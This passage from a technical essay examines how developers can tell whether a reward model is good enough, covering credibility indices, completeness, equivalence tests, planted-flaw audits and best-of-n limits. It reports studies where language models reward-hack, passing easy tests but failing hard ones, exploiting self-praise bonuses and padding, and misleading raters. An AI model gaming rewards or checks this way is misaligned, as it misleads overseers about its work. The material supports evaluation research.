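The most natural assumption is that people choose better when they know more and have more time. The correct answers in the reading task depend on this assumption, because they come from three to five people who worked without a time limit. A developer can apply the same idea to preference data by giving a sample of pairs to specialists, or to ordinary raters with sources and an hour to work. If their choices differ systematically from the original votes, a reward model trained on those votes has probably learned the effects of haste or ignorance.

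Raters' skill alone may not be enough to catch errors. The programmers in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The study didn't compare raters of different ability, so it can't show how much greater expertise would have helped. Specialists may also share other people's biases or have their own, such as a taste for jargon.

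Testing against known answers avoids this problem because the standard doesn't depend on what raters find convincing. A developer can write several hundred pairs, each with a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one, and count how often the reward model scores the wrong one higher. A reward model that predicts raters' votes perfectly can still do badly on this test.

The key has to be complete, though. Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and the language model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. When they rewarded full correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

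Even a complete answer key covers only questions with known answers. A reward model that gives low scores to confident errors in arithmetic may still give high scores to confident advice about whether to leave a job. If raters, even specialists, find reassuring advice more helpful than sound advice however long they think about it, a reward model that scores reassuring advice higher will match every vote a developer could collect.

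## What would show that a preference model is useful enough?

Since no set of votes can rule out every error, a developer has to decide which errors to tolerate. A significance test is a poor guide because its result depends on the number of votes as well as the size of the error. Suppose a reward model predicts that the longer response wins 71% of the time, and the true rate is 70%. With a million votes, the gap is 22 standard errors and the test rejects the model. If the true rate were 60% and the developer had 20 votes, a test at the 5% level would miss the 11-point error three times out of four.

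Joseph Berkson wrote in 1938 that a chi-square test will reject a normal curve fitted to 200,000 real observations of anything, and that if we know this in advance, there seems to be no use in testing a smaller sample. Lindsay and Liu (2009) quote the passage in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* and add examples. The blood pressures of 1,239 women looked almost perfectly normal on a graph, except in the tails, but a standard test rejected normality with a p-value of 0.0016. The same test did not reject normality for the heights of 2,603 women recorded to the millimetre, but did when the heights were rounded to the centimetre.

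In a 1976 paper, Box wrote that all models are wrong and advised looking for what is importantly wrong. This advice leaves open what counts as important, which can be defined in several ways.

### The sample size at which the model gives itself away

Lindsay and Liu use the problem with large samples to measure how well a model fits. Their credibility index, $N^*$, is the sample size at which a 5% test would reject the model half of the time. In much smaller samples, data from the model and data from the real world are hard to tell apart. For the blood pressure data, the index is 315, and the test would reject the model in only 13% of samples of size 100.

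To estimate the index, an analyst draws many small samples from a large dataset without replacement, tests the model on each, and looks for the size at which half of them fail. The full dataset should be at least ten times as large as the index. For a likelihood-ratio test there is also a quick approximation:

$$N^* \approx \frac{c}{2D}$$

Here $c$ is the test's 5% cutoff and $D$ is the per-observation KL divergence from the truth to the closest version of the model. Halving all the model's errors roughly quadruples the index.

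Lindsay and Liu apply this to two tables, one classifying 592 people by hair and eye colour and the other classifying 25,263 by income and number of children. Independence describes the larger table much better, with an index of 425 compared with 32 for the smaller one. The chi-square statistic for independence makes the larger table seem to fit worse, because it is 569 for that table and 138 for the smaller one.

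The index also makes two earlier examples comparable. For the pool in which half of the raters toss a coin, the Bradley–Terry model has an index of about 240 votes, spread evenly over the three pairs. For the cycle with majorities of 70%, 70% and 60%, its index is about 34 votes.

The index depends heavily on the choice of test, though. For the reward model that overrates padded responses, which make up 1% of the reference policy's output, a test of overall accuracy has an index of about 8,000 votes, while a test that looks only at pairs with one padded response has an index below 200. A developer who reports the 8,000 is mostly reporting how insensitive the overall test is to this flaw.

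### How much of the predictable variation does it capture?

An accuracy of 55% would be superb for predicting stock prices and terrible for predicting the motion of the planets. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to argue for comparing a model with the best that anyone could do from the same information. They define completeness as

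$$\frac{L_{\text{naive}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{naive}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

where $L$ is the average prediction error on new data. For votes, the natural choice is the log loss, the penalty used in fitting a reward model. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693. If the reward model's loss is 0.60 and the best attainable loss is 0.55, which isn't zero because raters disagree, then completeness is 0.093 divided by 0.143, or 65%.

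A completeness of 65% is within the range reported for other models of human behavior. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, while the best model they tried of how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, report 70% for choices between goods with several attributes, and over 90% for choices between lotteries and between payments at different times. Unlike the Bradley–Terry rule, their model allows similar options to be easier to compare. These figures come from experiments with a few numerical features, so they are only a rough guide for free text.

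Estimating the best attainable loss is the hard part. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that predicts each choice from other people's choices in the same situation. For a reward model, this requires many votes on each pair, as in the public dataset with 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. Even with 25 votes, if the table predicts each vote from the other 24, after some smoothing, its loss is too high by roughly 1/48, or 0.02. The developer would then measure a best loss of 0.57 and report a completeness of 76% instead of 65%.

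Completeness also depends on the comparison pairs and the inputs. Adding the rater's identity to the inputs lowers the best attainable loss, so the same reward model becomes less complete even though its predictions are no worse.

A model can be complete for an uninteresting reason, which is that it could have fitted anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this by inventing data. They generate many random patterns of behaviour, subject to basic conditions such as people preferring more money to less, and fit the model to each. Restrictiveness is the average of

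$$\frac{\text{error of the best-fitting version of the model}}{\text{error of the naive rule}}$$

A value near zero means that the model can fit almost any data. Prospect theory has only three parameters, but it also fit the invented data quite well, so its 95% is less impressive than it looks.

For the Bradley–Terry rule we can work out the answer. Draw the log-odds for every pair of $K$ responses at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, fit the scores by least squares, and the average share of squared error left over is

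$$\frac{K-2}{K}$$

This is zero with two responses per prompt, a third with three, and 80% with ten, so a good fit to ten responses per prompt is real evidence for using one score per response. Since a network can memorise its training comparisons, completeness is worth reporting only on held-out pairs.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, goes further and takes each theory's parameters from the earlier literature rather than fitting them to the evaluation data. Prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness, expected utility theory 85%, and a third theory, disappointment aversion, 3%. A developer could do something similar by freezing a reward model and measuring its completeness on another team's prompts and raters.

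A reward model can have high completeness and still be unsafe to train on. Suppose one in 10,000 responses is padded instead of one in 100, with the same scores as before. Completeness is then about 99%, but with $\tau = 0.05$ the best policy pads 96% of its responses.

### Making the model prove that its error is small

An ordinary test assumes that the model is right until the data show otherwise. In 1954, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed testing whether a model is close enough rather than exactly right, which solves Berkson's problem. But their test still started by assuming that the model was close enough, so a model could pass because there was too little data to reject it.

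An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The developer states a tolerance $\delta$ in advance and assumes that the model's error is at least that large. The model passes only if the data rule this out. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the error must lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Drug regulators use tests of this kind to approve generic medicines.

Suppose the tolerance is 3 points in the bin of pairs where one response is much longer, for which the model predicts 71%. With 400 votes, the 90% interval extends 3.7 points either side of the estimate, which is wider than the tolerance, so the model can't pass even if the observed rate is exactly 71%. If the model is right, the developer needs about 2,000 votes for an 80% chance of showing it. Collecting that many votes is expensive, but a small dataset no longer makes it easier for a bad model to pass.

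A published audit can find no significant effects without establishing that the effects are negligible. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests how reward models hold up when someone alters the prompts or responses, and reports an effect size with each significance test. Internlm2-7b-reward had significant effects for seven of ten kinds of alteration. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had none, which is clearly better, but its largest estimated effect was 0.131. To show that this effect is negligible, a developer would need an interval around the estimate and a tolerance to compare it with.

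### Where the tolerance comes from

The value of $\delta$ has to come from how the model will be used, because statistics can't supply it. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) treats a model as a tool for a task and recommends matching the evaluation effort to the complexity and consequences of the decision. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes an example from climate science, in which researchers excluded some climate models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

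On this view, a model is adequate for a purpose if using it in a particular way under particular conditions would very probably achieve that purpose. Whether a reward model is adequate therefore depends on the whole setup, including the language model it scores, the prompts, the training algorithm and $\tau$. Some of the reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved a policy from a different model series, so a developer can't assume that a reward model judged adequate in someone else's setup will be adequate in their own.

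Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker judge processed data by their adequacy for a purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this may not be a good standard when the people who produce the data aren't the people who use them. Public preference datasets have this problem, because whoever collected the votes couldn't check them against purposes that other developers thought of later. This seems to me more a reason for users to check the data themselves than an objection to the standard.

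For training a policy, the tolerance follows from the formula for the best policy, in which an error of $\delta$ in the score gap between two responses multiplies their odds by $e^{\delta/\tau}$. Suppose a developer can accept odds that are wrong by a factor of two. The table gives the largest error allowed and, for pairs of about equally good responses, the number of votes needed for an 80% chance of showing that an accurate model is within that limit.

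| $\tau$ | Error allowed in the score gap | Error allowed in the win rate, in points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 17 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.7 | 7,100 |

Those votes cover one feature, such as length. The same reward model could pass easily at $\tau = 1$ but require too many votes to check at $\tau = 0.1$.

### Would the check have caught a bad model?

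The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim is severely tested only if it has passed a test that "probably would have found flaws, were they present". Brian Haig quotes this in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019). For a simple check, severity is close to statistical power. A test on 50 pairs would detect the 11-point error in the length bin only about 40% of the time, so passing it is hardly worth reporting.

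Nobody can calculate the power of a whole audit, which may include graphs, searches by a language model and an analyst's judgement. A developer can measure it by planting flaws:

1. Choose a flaw and a size that would matter for the intended use, for example an extra 0.5 for every 200 words.
2. Add it to the scores of a copy of the reward model, or retrain a copy on altered labels.
3. Give the altered copies and some unaltered ones to analysts who don't know which is which, with the rules for judging their reports fixed beforehand.
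4. Count how many planted flaws they find, and how often they report the same flaw in an unaltered copy.

The developer should plant each flaw in both directions. If the reward model already underrates long responses by 0.5, adding 0.5 to their scores corrects the error, and the analysts will rightly find nothing. A few trials also leave the detection rate uncertain. If the analysts catch 18 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from 68% to 99%.

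*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) followed much the same plan for models that predict whether patients will die or become dependent. The researchers fixed the judging rules before training any model and sealed the list of flaws. The AI auditor could only send queries to the models. In all three runs, it found a reversed effect of being unconscious, which changed the predictions for 1% of patients, but by a large amount. It missed a reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder all three times, although this changed the predictions for 18% of patients. It found a reversed effect of atrial fibrillation every time, although that flaw was about the same size as the visuospatial one. I wouldn't have guessed these results from the sizes of the flaws, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

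Planted flaws can also show that a check is useless. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge, adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a particular feature, such as self-praise. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without it. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that relies on an AI judge, by 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have preferred the model trained with the bonus.

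Accuracy can be a weak check too. Wu trained reward models after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in up to half of the comparisons. As one would expect, accuracy did not track the average score gap, since a moderate number of random swaps shrinks the gaps without changing which response usually wins. Swapping 16% of comparisons halved the average gap in one network, while a larger network required 33%. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, so a network trained on purely random labels still learned to favour length.

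Planting a flaw measures how severely an audit tests only for similar flaws. An audit that catches every planted length bias may still miss a flaw that nobody thought to plant.

### Ranking chatbots

A leaderboard can be useful despite large errors in the odds, as long as the order is right, and mistakes in the order hardly matter when two chatbots are nearly equal. A sensible tolerance would therefore limit how much worse off someone is by following the ranking than by picking the best chatbot.

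Suppose the developer accepts a loss of 2 percentage points, so that the top-ranked chatbot must win at least 48% of votes against any rival. If the top-ranked chatbot and a rival are equal, about 3,900 direct votes between them give an 80% chance of showing that the top-ranked one meets this threshold. Large leaderboards have that many votes for some pairs. Bakshi and colleagues found a misfit in Chatbot Arena, where related models get more decisive votes than their scores imply. The preference model would probably pass despite this misfit, because correcting it barely changed the order.

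The model would also be disqualified if a rival clearly beat its top-ranked chatbot in direct votes. The same would be true if adding or removing a weak chatbot changed which chatbot ranked first, as in the example where response C decided between A and B, or if reweighting the votes to match the intended users and their prompts changed the ranking.

If a reward model or AI judge does the ranking in place of people, developers usually defend it with a correlation. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much a user could lose by relying on an evaluator with a given correlation. With $K$ candidates, the correlation $r$ guarantees nothing unless

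$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

A correlation of 0.9 no longer provides the guarantee when there are fifteen or more candidates. RewardBench 2 reports a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-n results across 113 reward models, but with that many models the correlation would have to exceed 0.987. AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chatbots, reports a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models, which is also too low to provide the guarantee.

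These are worst cases over every evaluator that could have produced the correlation, including many that nobody would build. They show that a correlation is the wrong evidence, not that the rankings are bad. Viola recommends publishing the real outcomes and the evaluator's scores for every candidate and task, so that users can work out the loss for their own choice. One useful summary is the largest gap in real outcomes between any two candidates that the evaluator puts in the wrong order. This is the most that someone could lose by using the evaluator to choose from any subset of the candidates.

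A reward model can also rank the chatbots correctly on every task and still give the worst one the highest average score, if it exaggerates the gaps on a task where that chatbot does well. Averaging win rates instead of scores limits how much any one prompt can count.

### Choosing the best of a few responses

Best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than $n$ times as probable, so an error can do only limited damage when $n$ is small. This is what happens with the original padded example, where padding makes up 1% of the responses and gets the highest score:

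| $n$ | Share of picks that are padded | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.29 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.55 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.85 |

The reward model is quite useful for picking from 16 responses but harmful for picking from 256. Liu and colleagues warn that sampling more responses makes it easier to find ones that exploit the reward model's errors. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that with an inaccurate reward model, the shortfall from the best result levels off above zero as the number of responses grows.

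Whether a preference model is useful enough also depends on what the developer is trying to improve. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n sampling is about as good as any comparable method at winning comparisons, but not at raising average quality. These goals differ because a method can win most comparisons by a little and lose the rest by a lot.

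Sufficient evidence is easy to collect in this case, because the developer can test the exact responses that users will see. With $n$ fixed, the developer can collect new prompts and have raters compare the reward model's pick with a random response from the same batch. If the pick truly wins 60% of the time, about 150 prompts give an 80% chance of showing that it beats a random choice. The developer can also inspect the picks for serious failures. If none of 300 is harmful, the rate of harmful picks is below 1% with 95% confidence.

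Among the indirect measures, accuracy within each prompt looks best. Viola reanalysed Frick and colleagues' data, in which reward models choose from 32 answers to each question. Pairwise accuracy within each prompt had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how well the choices turned out, compared with 0.64 for a correlation that pooled scores across prompts. Pooling did worse, as expected, because the overall level of a prompt's scores is arbitrary.

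I would disqualify a reward model for this use if the responses it picks are worse than random ones on any important type of prompt, or if quality is falling at an $n$ slightly larger than the one planned. In the padded example, the true reward drops to 0.43 at $n = 32$, so a developer planning to use $n = 16$ would be close to the point where quality falls.

### Training a policy for a long time

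With long training, the developer can't test the final responses in advance, because the policy hasn't written them yet. Good results on the original data are necessary but never sufficient, even for a repaired model. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes three possible results of trying to remove a bias from a reward model: the repair works, it moves the bias to another feature, or it overcorrects and makes the policy worse. The paper proves that all three can look identical on any fixed set of responses, even to an auditor who knows the true reward. None of the 30 published repair methods it surveys came with the evidence needed to tell the three results apart.

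In the paper's experiment, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test would not have revealed the damage. The paper recommends trying each repair on at least two starting policies, using either best-of-n sampling or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

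One could object that "useful enough" has no meaning here because no level of error on the original data is low enough for every case. Any threshold a developer names would then be arbitrary, and meeting it would prove nothing about the outcome.

I think this is correct about a reward model considered alone, but a developer also controls how far the policy moves. Suppose a failure has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy and $p$ under the trained one. Whatever the reward model's errors,

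$$p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}$$

For a one-in-a-million failure, a divergence of 1 caps $p$ at just under 10%, and a divergence of 10 caps it at 76%. This guarantee is weak and soon becomes useless as training continues, but it requires no assumptions about the reward model. A developer can justify training up to a certain divergence, and then needs new evidence to continue.

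At each checkpoint, that evidence should include blind votes between the new policy and the last one accepted. Suppose the developer requires evidence that the new policy wins at least 45% of the votes. About 620 votes give an 80% chance of showing this if the two policies are equal, and about 150 are enough if the new one truly wins 55%. Small losses can add up over ten checkpoints, so the developer should also compare each new policy with the starting one. A covariance forecast recalculated on the current responses can suggest which features to watch next. The developer should stop the run if the reward keeps rising but the policy's share of the votes doesn't, or if an untargeted feature such as confidence drifts and accuracy on questions with known answers falls.

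Planted flaws can show how often to check. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, the policy began to exploit the planted bias between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, and never did in the other two. After the exploitation began, the shortcut usually became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. In that setup, a developer who collected votes every 200 steps could easily have discovered the exploitation too late.

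Blind votes can't reveal errors that the raters share. When prompts have no known answers to test against, the most defensible option is to keep the policy close to its starting point.
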